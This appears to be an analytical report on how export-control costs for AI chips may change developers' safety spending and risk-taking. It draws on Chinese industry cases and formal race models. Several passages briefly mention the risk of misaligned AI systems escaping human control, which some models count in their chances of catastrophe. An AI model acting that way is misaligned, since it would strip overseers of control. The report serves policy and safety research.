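# How the Cost of Technological Self-Reliance Affects Safety Spending and Risk-Taking in an AI Race

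## How extra costs could change safety decisions

Building a large AI model takes compute, the computing power on which developers train, test and run their models. Most compute comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Developers in China and elsewhere treat accelerators from the American company Nvidia as the standard for training. A developer that cannot buy them must use slower chips, rent good ones abroad or turn to smugglers, all of which cost more for the same work. To cover the difference, it can get more money from investors or a ministry, make customers wait longer for answers, spend less on its next model, or cut the staff and computers that check whether a model is safe to release. How often developers cut safety checks is an open question. It predates AI, since airlines, carmakers and weapons programmes cut off from foreign suppliers have faced similar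 extra costs.

The extra cost of self-reliance falls on compute, an AI developer's largest expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that compute made up about 57 percent of expenses at Minimax and 62 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, and about 70 percent at Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $192 million on compute and $72 million on staff. If compute had cost a quarter more, the extra $48 million would have equalled two-thirds of its staff spending. Z.ai had no profit to absorb the increase, since it took in only $27 million.

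Export controls, which forbid sales to certain countries or firms or require a licence for them, have made this a practical matter for China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, then tightened the rules several times, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). It has since loosened some controls, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip with a 25 per cent tariff, but still bans the most advanced chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered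 in China.

### The self-reliance premium

The self-reliance premium is the extra money, time and engineering effort that an actor spends to make at home what it could otherwise buy abroad. Unlike higher prices, lost time and diverted engineers rarely appear in financial accounts. They may matter more for safety, because subsidies can offset higher prices but not lost time.

Regulators encouraged the Chinese developer DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors after it released its R1 model in January 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times, the team could not complete a successful training run for its next model, even with Huawei's engineers on site. TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems* adds that the company postponed a launch planned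 for May 2025 and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascend for inference (running the finished model). The article also attributes part of the delay to slow data labelling.

Some of that effort was an investment in later models. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek said its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, was optimized for Ascend. But adapting models to domestic chips still takes engineering time, which Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe as part of the cost of scarce chips in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. After reading 1,604 Chinese AI job postings, Epoch AI (2026) guessed that developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the initial training of large models.

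Some of the extra cost comes from Beijing rather than Washington, because Beijing limits chip imports to build a domestic industry. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under Chinese import licences granted case by case, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A premium costs developers as much when their own government chooses it as when it is imposed from abroad. But its effect on safety decisions is harder to interpret when their own government chooses it, because that government also sets their safety rules.

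### Four routes from premium to risk

Extra costs affect safety most directly through the budget. A frontier developer, meaning a company or institute that trains models near the highest capability of the day, divides its chips among research into stronger models, research into safer ones, and service to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes a baseline split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If compute became 25 percent more expensive and the developer's budget stayed fixed, it could afford only 80 units of compute for every 100 it had before. Scrapping safety research would recover only 5 of the missing 20 units, so most of the cut would have to fall elsewhere, whatever the developer thinks of safety. Safety research could still be an early target, though, because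 customers would not immediately notice its loss.

Customers do seem to get compute first. *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that daily demand already took up the vast majority of the company's compute. Lin was explaining the lack of room for long-term research and did not mention safety, but safety work would have to draw on the same remaining compute. Several developers in Shanghai did link scarcity to safety, telling Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. These developers want more chips, so they have an interest in making that claim. According to the same account, they treat safety as a compliance obligation, so it is doubtful that extra chips would go to testing.

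Safety testing may cost very rich developers too little for the premium to affect it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the yearly cost of a serious testing effort at perhaps $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train a future OpenAI model, or about a thousandth. For Z.ai, at its 2025 rate of spending, $25 million would have been about 4 percent of a year's expenses. The essay also reports that, according to people inside AI companies, most of the burden would be complexity and personnel, and the switch to domestic chips takes up skilled personnel. Safety research can cost far more than testing. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. A commitment that large would be an obvious target for savings.

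Pressure to catch up can raise risk even where the safety budget survives. The premium slows a developer that is already behind, and each week of testing then delays its product further. The developer may respond by tolerating more risk, accepting a greater probability or size of harm in exchange for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this is a bad trade in AI, where a lead lasts months and the risks taken to gain it can be permanent, but a developer may make it anyway. The gap in resources is wide. Caixin Global (2026) cites a venture investor's figures for 2026 AI computing budgets of more than $800 billion among American technology giants and about $100 billion in China.

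A company that is far behind won't necessarily become reckless. If it sees no chance of winning, it may settle for selling cheap, dependable models, but it has more reason to gamble if it thinks a single gamble could close the gap. Researchers at the Beijing meeting where Lin spoke put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20 percent, which is consistent with either response.

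A sanctioned actor loses some things it cannot buy at home at any price. Foreign suppliers provide parts whose failure history is known, manuals, training, warnings about faults that other customers have found, and sometimes inspectors with the power to stop work. An airline that loses these may fly less safely even if its maintenance budget stays the same. The parallel with AI is partial, because a poor aircraft part can bring down the aircraft, whereas a poor chip mostly makes training slower. AI developers therefore lose more safety from being cut off from shared test methods and outside evaluators than from having worse chips.

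Analysts disagree about whether chip controls cause that loss. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* addresses the argument that an antagonized China will not take safety advice from the country that cut it off. It replies that governments and institutions such as RAND work on controls, while the advice usually comes from other groups, such as METR and Concordia, that engage with Chinese counterparts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the technology rivalry has impeded an international framework for AI safety. That may be true, but the rivalry would exist without chip controls, and neither piece isolates the effect of the controls.

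The last route is centralization, in which the state or a single organization takes over decisions about funding, equipment, research or release from separate firms. Whoever pays the extra cost of self-reliance gains a claim to decide how the money is spent. A shortage of chips may also be a technical reason to pool them under central control. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States and about 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, and argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the American leaders. Central control can raise risk if officials set launch dates for political reasons, or if a single mistaken judgment spreads through the whole programme with no rival firm whose work might reveal the mistake.

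### Forces in the other direction

A laggard's systems are weaker, so they can do less harm. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an account of visits to most of the leading developers in 2026, estimates that Chinese models trail the American frontier by three to nine months. This protection is temporary, since the laggard eventually reaches each level of capability. The lag still helps then, because others have met the dangers of that level first and may have found defences.

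Slower progress also leaves more time for safety work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a cap on chip production partly for this reason, but warns that it would raise prices for buyers who already struggle to afford compute. Gan notes that a slower developer learns more about safety before reaching each new level of capability, but also spends longer exposed to the dangers of the level it has reached. More expensive compute makes developers cut back on capability as well as safety, so a higher price can make the world safer or less safe in the race model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023).

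High costs can make an operator more careful. An operator that cannot replace a wrecked machine, or would need years to do so, has good reason to maintain it. But this incentive applies only to accidents that destroy the operator's own property. If a stranger uses a published model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer loses no chips, and a reactor that contaminates the farms downwind may keep running.

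A state sponsor may also demand inspections. It has money at stake and will take the blame for a disaster, and unlike a foreign customer, it can order the work to stop. But inspectors look for the harms that worry their superiors. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to AI systems that escape human control. A developer could therefore pass strict inspections without being tested for the harms that most concern safety researchers abroad.

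### Three outcomes that can come apart

Safety investment is the money, staff, time and compute that an actor spends on preventing accidents and misuse, including testing before release. Deployment risk is the harm that may follow from what the actor puts into use. Centralization concerns who makes decisions about both. Each of the three can change without the others. A developer can dismiss half its testers without endangering anyone if its model is weak and only a few customers can reach it. Deployment risk can rise even when a developer keeps all its testers, for example if it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, because it cannot withdraw the model if it later discovers a problem. A ministry can take over a programme and double the inspections, then ignore their findings to meet a symbolic deadline such as an anniversary.

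The share of compute that a developer gives to safety can be a misleading measure of its safety investment. If a developer loses half its chips and still gives 5 percent of its compute to safety, its priorities are the same but its safety compute has halved. Ownership is also an unreliable guide to control. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, yet the Interconnects account reports finding no hint of top-level officials influencing technical decisions at the companies on the tour.

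### What a comparison has to show

If a sanctioned developer tests little and releases quickly, that shows almost nothing about the effect of the extra cost, because the developer might have done the same with all the chips it wanted. Chinese AI companies work under regulators with other priorities, and many of their researchers, according to the Interconnects account, have no developed views on the long-term social risks of their models. Money is also short for other reasons. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. Nor does a good safety record show that the extra cost had no effect, since the record might have been better without it.

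The evidence has to come from a contrast. The same actor before the cut-off is one candidate, though other things change with time. A similar actor that kept its suppliers is another. American developers make a poor match for Chinese ones, being richer and subject to different law; a Chinese company that trains on Nvidia chips in an offshore data centre would be a closer match for one that trains on Huawei's at home. Four questions apply to any such case, whether it concerns an airline, a bomb or a language model:

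1. How large was the extra cost, in money, time and engineering effort, and who bore it?
2. What happened to safety, counting investment and deployment risk separately, and did control pass to the state?
3. How did a comparable actor without that cost behave over the same period?
4. What else could explain the result, such as poverty, secrecy, weak regulation or a deadline that would have existed anyway?

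## What race models predict when one side pays more for computing power

The simplest model of a dangerous AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include prices. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

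Extra costs for one team would act like a lower capability, c. Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. For the second team, winning this way is worth about s − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

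At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If an embargo weakens the trailing team and widens the lead to 0.3, the chance falls to 70 percent. But if the embargo hits a team that would otherwise have been well ahead, the lead shrinks and the race becomes more dangerous. The trailing team's precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner's system can fail.

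How much the leader can relax also depends on enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same rule to argue that developers who pledged to give away much of the prize would race less, because a loser would have less to fear from a rival's victory.

Adding teams to this race usually makes disaster more likely. When μ and e are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 percent with five. When capabilities are public, the chances are 67 and 83 percent. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

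Knowing how close rivals are is dangerous in this model because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. But a team may also learn that no rival is close, which gives it less reason to cut them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) weighed these two effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that public information is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

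### Putting a price on compute

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, competitors have to buy their capability. Each player buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. Two equations turn compute into results:

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

B is the player's skill at turning compute into performance, and β is how quickly performance grows as compute is added. With β at 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. A and α are the corresponding parameters for safety. The last term contains the safety-performance trade-off, θ. If θ is positive, a more capable system costs more to make equally safe. If it is zero, capability doesn't affect the cost of safety, and if it is negative, more capable systems cost less to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low or negative for self-driving cars, since people are unlikely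 to buy a car that isn't both capable and safe.

In this model, s is the odds against disaster, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used a probability. The probability of safety is s/(1 + s), so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance of safety.

A player's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance:

qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

A weaker player therefore keeps some chance, whereas in the earlier model the highest score always won. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster costs each player d, and everyone pays for compute. Player i's expected payoff is:

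uᵢ = σᵢqᵢ − (1 − Σσⱼqⱼ)dᵢ − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Here σᵢ is the probability that no disaster happens if player i wins, and the sum runs over all the players.

Jensen and colleagues combined the players' risks in two ways. In their base case, any player's system can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of every player's chance of safety. Two players who each have a 90 percent chance of safety then have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster. In the alternative, only the winner's system can do harm, and the same two players have a 90 percent chance. The choice matters most for a laggard, because a careless laggard seldom wins and so seldom hurts anyone in the alternative case. The base case better fits a disaster such as a pathogen escaping from a losing laboratory.

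Claim 1 of the paper concerns identical players who all face the same price. Dearer compute makes the outcome safer if, and only if, θ is greater than α/β. To see why, multiply both of a player's inputs by some number c. Performance changes by a factor of c^β. Safety gains a factor of c^α from its own compute and a factor of c^(−θβ) from the change in performance, so:

s(cXₛ, cXₚ) = c^(α − θβ) · s(Xₛ, Xₚ)

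If α is smaller than θβ, the exponent is negative and a player that shrinks everything in proportion becomes safer.

Suppose α = β = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1 (a 10 percent chance of disaster), and both inputs are halved. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, an 11.7 percent chance of disaster. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1, an 8.5 percent chance. If θ is 1, the odds stay the same. This example shows only how safety scales with the inputs. In a solved equilibrium, the players would choose new amounts of each input and respond to one another.

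A realistic premium changes these odds very little. If compute costs a quarter more and a developer cuts its compute for both capability and safety by a fifth to stay within budget, its chance of disaster rises from 10 percent to 10.5 percent if θ is 0.5, and falls to 9.5 percent if θ is 1.5. The developer's choice of what to cut matters more. Suppose it had 50 units for capability and 5 for safety, and can now afford only 44 in total. With θ at 0.5, keeping all 5 safety units lowers the chance of disaster to about 9.5 percent, because the system is weaker but checked equally well. Halving the safety units instead raises it to 13 percent.

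The answer therefore depends on θ, whose value Jensen and colleagues leave open. They cite work on language models in which helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size, which suggests that safety can keep up with scale. But a model that gives harmless answers in conversation is very different from a system trusted to run a laboratory, and θ could be much higher for the laboratory system.

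### When only one player pays more

An embargo raises the price for one side. A higher price alone does not tilt a player towards performance, because it raises the cost of both uses of compute equally. The tilt comes from the player's changed position in the race. Differentiating the payoff in the base case shows how a player splits its compute:

Xₚ/Xₛ = (β/α) · [(1 + s) · q(1 − q)/(q + d) − θ]

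The numerator q(1 − q) measures how much a little more performance improves a player's chance of winning. The denominator q + d is what the player stands to lose in a disaster, which is its chance at the prize plus the direct harm d. If d is close to zero, the fraction is about 1 − q, so a player favours performance more as it falls further behind, because it has less to lose. The leader favours performance less because it has a valuable position to protect and gains less from extra performance.

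A large d changes the laggard's behaviour. For a given s, the fraction is highest when q, the laggard's chance of winning, equals √(d² + d) − d, which is 23 percent when d is 0.1 and 41 percent when d is 1. A player that would suffer badly from a disaster is most tempted to cut corners when it is only slightly behind, and becomes more careful as its chance of winning falls. A player that would suffer little keeps taking risks when it is much further behind.

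Jensen and colleagues plotted only the combined safety of all players, which can hide what happens to the laggard. The table below shows solutions to their equations for a case they did not publish, in which two otherwise identical players compete and one pays double. In this case, α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1, d = 0, the leader's price is 1, and either player's system can cause a disaster. The levels of risk depend on these arbitrary constants, so only the changes are informative.

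| Trade-off θ | Each player's own risk, equal prices | Laggard's own risk, paying double | Leader's own risk, rival paying double | Combined risk, equal prices | Combined risk, laggard paying double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 38.3% | 40.2% |
| 1.0 | 13.9% | 14.6% | 13.0% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 1.5 | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.7% | 17.8% | 16.9% |

In the middle row, the laggard cuts its performance compute by about 50 percent and its safety compute by about 55 percent. The leader, under less pressure, puts 8 percent more compute into safety and 6 percent less into performance. The laggard becomes more dangerous, but the leader becomes safer by enough to keep combined risk unchanged. Combined risk rises if the trade-off is weaker, because the leader's added safety no longer makes up for the laggard's cuts. With a stronger trade-off, even the laggard becomes safer because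 its system is so much less capable.

The laggard's safety budget is a poor guide to these effects. In the middle row, each unit of compute costs twice as much, so the laggard's spending on safety falls by only about 11 percent even though the compute it buys for safety falls by more than half.

Charging the laggard more for compute affects safety differently from charging the leader less. Under Claim 2 of Jensen and colleagues, if d is above zero and one player gets compute cheaply enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty, because that player can outcompete every rival and still afford a great deal of safety. A premium can also drive rivals out of contention, but it doesn't give the leader cheap compute to make its own system safe. Small discounts can reduce safety, however. Unless θ was low, overall safety declined at first as the price for one player fell, and recovered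 only when the discount became very large.

In Claim 3, one player is more skilled and gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and a subsidy halves the price of compute for one side. When any player can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidizing the stronger player is less safe than subsidizing the weaker one. Both would otherwise have invested in safety, but the wider gap pushes the weaker player to spend less on it. When θ is high enough, subsidizing the stronger player is safer than subsidizing the weaker one, because neither wants to spend much on safety and a longer lead eases some of the pressure on the stronger player. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plotted, giving no subsidy was safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the stronger player is again the safer of the two subsidies whenever θ is above −1.

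Higher compute prices for the weaker side widen the gap in the same way, but they also reduce the total compute used in the race. The case for chip controls as a safety measure is therefore strongest if greater capability makes safety much more expensive, or if a losing developer can do little harm. It is not clear that either condition holds for AI, where a developer that is months behind can still release a dangerous model.

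Jensen and colleagues found that giving cheaper compute to the more careful player is often not the safest choice when that player is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. Its reckless rival responds to the disadvantage by neglecting safety, and the careful player cannot always compensate. In many settings of the model, overall safety was higher when the reckless player got the discount. This suggests that a premium does the most harm when it falls on a player that cares little about accidents.

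The model also covers only part of what an embargo does. Compute is its only input, so it captures a shortage of money directly but lost time only indirectly, as lower skill B. A developer cut off from foreign test methods and fault reports would have a lower A, and its safety odds would fall in direct proportion even if it bought as much compute as before. The prize is fixed, so players don't value a better system for its own sake, and they cannot enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims with a numerical solver at a finite set of points and accepted those that held at every point. This is not a proof, so the claims could fail between the points tested.

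### How far behind the laggard is

The lack of an option to quit matters because a laggard may well prefer to give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models states that can either deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its dangers or wait. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety for a chance to take the lead. In that case, catching up reduces the danger to everyone, because the laggard no longer needs to take that risk.

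A premium can therefore raise or lower the laggard's incentive to gamble, depending on how far behind it leaves the laggard. A modest premium may put an equal competitor slightly behind and give it a reason to gamble. A much larger one may put victory out of reach and remove that reason. If so, a middling premium is the most dangerous, and a comparison between actors that paid no premium and actors that paid a ruinous one could miss this effect. Firms close to bankruptcy face a similar choice between gambling and retreating. Whether China's AI developers are close enough to gamble depends partly on the actual size of the gap in chips.

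A gap between the leader and the laggard can also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of that work, the leader has a reason to offer such a deal if the two are not too close. An embargo could widen the gap enough for such a deal, but it would also withhold the knowledge that the leader could offer in exchange.

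Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors would not slow down even if the technology were very dangerous. In Tan's model, a catastrophe strikes every player, including one that held back, so the loss counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out. Because the winner takes nearly everything, only the fear of coming second is left to drive the decision. A larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

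Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's system advances beyond that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

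In Tan's model, a player that pauses only leaves the choice to its rival, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, because safety knowledge catches up and the rival can see the pause and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to better describe a race in which one side is clearly ahead. Tan's model is harder to dismiss when two rivals are level and either could finish within weeks.

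In the safer of the two equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader holds back. It races to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower always races, but this adds no danger while it is catching up, because the risk depends only on the more capable system. A fast follower is therefore not a sign that the two sides are in the more dangerous equilibrium. If a weaker system can cause a disaster by itself, as in the base case of Jensen and colleagues, the follower's racing can be dangerous even while it is behind.

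Restraint of this kind depends on what each side can see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that can hide their progress for a time find it harder to hold back, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop but never restart, and if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes. An embargo may increase such suspicions, because a country that makes its own chips can keep the number secret, whereas a foreign supplier knows roughly how many its customers have bought.

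### More competitors and shared findings

Scarce compute could reduce the number of competitors by driving some developers out of the race or into mergers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimated how much that might matter in a scenario that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers in the model are identical, and each always gives 5 percent of its compute to safety. The model therefore cannot show whether paying more for compute leads a developer to cut its safety budget, but it does distinguish between two reasons developers might rush.

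Each developer asks whether one more month of delay is worth it. Delay gives safety research time to lower the danger, and V is the amount of accumulated hazard that an extra month removes. Racing developers speed up until:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A single authority setting one pace for everybody would stop at V = r, where r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. Each of N developers counts only 1/N of the danger it creates, which raises the threshold to 0.75 percent when there are three. Competition adds a second term, which depends on κ, the advantage that a month's head start gives in winning the market, and π, the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Gan chose κ so that developers would put half their compute into capability research, and at that value the second term adds 7.5 percentage points to the threshold.

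In this scenario, three racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while a common pace takes 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference between racing and coordination. It explains 44 percent if the starting danger is 25 percent rather than 75.

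The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent with two developers instead of three, and rises to 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that an additional developer changes incentives but adds no danger of its own. When each developer does add a fixed danger, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan computed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) reaches a related result using a different method. According to Gan's summary, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts those resources toward speed.

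That gives a government short of chips a safety argument for pooling them in one laboratory, but the argument applies only to the domestic part of the race. A merged national laboratory may face more pressure from abroad than the separate laboratories did, because it is now close enough to the foreign leader to compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a hostile laggard becomes more dangerous when it gets that close.

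Slowing one competitor achieves much less than slowing all of them. When one of the three developers in Gan's model almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The developer in this example slows by choice, while an embargoed one would be slow for lack of chips, but rivals have much the same reason to continue their capability research in both cases.

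In theory, publishing research could slow developers to the same coordinated pace as a common rule would, without anyone forcing them. If every developer immediately published every capability finding, none could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each would weigh the full danger against its own gain. Gan warns that real publication falls short of this because findings come out late, some research stays private, and foreign rivals read what domestic developers publish.

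An open-weight model is a particularly poor match for this ideal. It gives competitors a finished product, often without the methods behind it, and only after its maker has had a head start. Gan's model also includes only the danger of misaligned systems escaping their developers' control, so the result doesn't account for the risk that people will download an open-weight model and misuse it.

### A follower that learns safety more slowly

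*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling a country under chip controls. A leading country and a follower advance through the same scenario, with the follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the follower catches up. At the start it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

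If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses its capability research for 12 months and keeps working on safety, the chance falls to 29 percent. The follower needs the same 12 months to catch up, so the leader can't safely pause for longer. Gan also modeled policies that slow the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time to only 13.3 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 24 percent in the first two cases and 18 percent in the third.

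Chip restrictions therefore help in this model, though less than keeping discoveries secret. The model's assumptions nearly guarantee this benefit, because the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate however scarce its chips become. Gan assumed the figure of one-half and did not estimate it. If a follower short of chips took them from its safety researchers, the rate would fall, which would remove some of the benefit. If scarcity mainly slowed its capability research, the follower would reach each dangerous level of capability with more safety knowledge than it would have without the restrictions.

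Gan's main case also favours delay by assuming that the danger ends everywhere as soon as either country completes the scenario, perhaps because the winner's AI can then defend against the loser's. When Gan let both countries run to completion, a 24-month pause by both left a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent in the main case. A slow and careless follower is therefore a very serious problem unless the leader's success makes it harmless.

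### What real cases would have to reveal

An actor's extra costs and accident record aren't enough to choose between these models. Most of their results depend on θ, which probably differs from one technology to another. Flying fewer and simpler routes does not make an airline's aircraft much safer, so θ should be low and a premium should do harm. A reactor run at lower power may well be easier to control, which points to a higher θ. A case could reveal the difference if the actor scaled back its ambitions under pressure and its accident rate, per flight or per unit of output, then changed.

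Measuring safety effort requires counting inspectors, spare parts, test hours or chips, because spending can stay almost steady even as it buys far fewer of them. Each actor's safety also needs to be measured separately from that of the whole field, since a leader under less pressure can become safer while a laggard becomes more dangerous. The remaining risk depends on whether the laggard is still dangerous after it loses. A firm that loses a market may withdraw its product, but a losing weapons programme still has its reactors and waste.

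The laggard's view of the race is harder to observe. It includes how likely the laggard thought it was to win before and after the cut-off, whether it could have quit, and whether its leaders feared defeat more than an accident. When the laggard is a government, minutes and memoirs sometimes record these judgments, but people writing after an accident have reason to say they had no choice.

No model gives the rate at which a cut-off actor learns about safety, so Gan had to assume one-half. A measured rate could come from an airline that stopped receiving its manufacturer's fault reports, or from a weapons programme whose foreign advisers left, if it kept honest records of its own failures.

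## What firms short of money do about safety

Firms run short of money for many reasons unrelated to embargoes, such as recessions, heavy debts or falling prices for their products. Their accident records help show how tighter budgets affect safety when they haven't lost foreign parts or advice and no government is racing a rival.

Cutting safety spending is tempting because it saves money immediately, while any harm comes later, if at all. Industrial safety managers repeatedly named budgets as an obstacle in conversations with Cohn and Wardlaw for *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). Few companies track what they spend on safety, but the drilling company Patterson-UTI estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7 percent of its total income. Some of the cost is lost production, for example when a rule keeps a faulty machine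 locked until someone repairs it. A firm may put off such measures even when they would pay for themselves within a few years.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm also has less reason to prevent an accident if it could not pay for all the damage. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment proof", because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect the full amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a firm that chooses a level of care, which costs x and leaves a probability p(x) of an accident. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L, where L is the harm from an accident. But a firm whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimizes x + p(x)y.

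Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage, and a $1 million safety programme would cut its probability from 3 percent to 1 percent. The programme prevents $2 million of expected damage, so it is worth the money. But a firm with $30 million in assets can lose at most $30 million, so the programme reduces its own expected loss by only $600,000, and the firm does better financially to skip it. The break-even point is $50 million in assets. An extra cost that reduced a firm's assets from $60 million to $40 million would remove its financial reason to run the programme, even though the firm could still easily afford it.

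This example assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing. A firm with $40 million would then run the programme, because it would expect to lose $1.2 million (3 percent of its assets) by skipping it. A firm with $30 million would still skip it, because its expected loss would be $900,000.

Poor firms are also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If the firm with $30 million bought full cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Compulsory insurance solves the problem if insurers can check a firm's precautions and charge accordingly. Shavell found that if they can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any care.

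Texas provided a test of this theory in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Violations of water protection rules then fell noticeably among small drillers but barely changed among large ones. Both groups operated in the same state over the same years, so the contrast is good evidence that the rule caused the improvement. Some of the improvement came from small drillers producing less or closing. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

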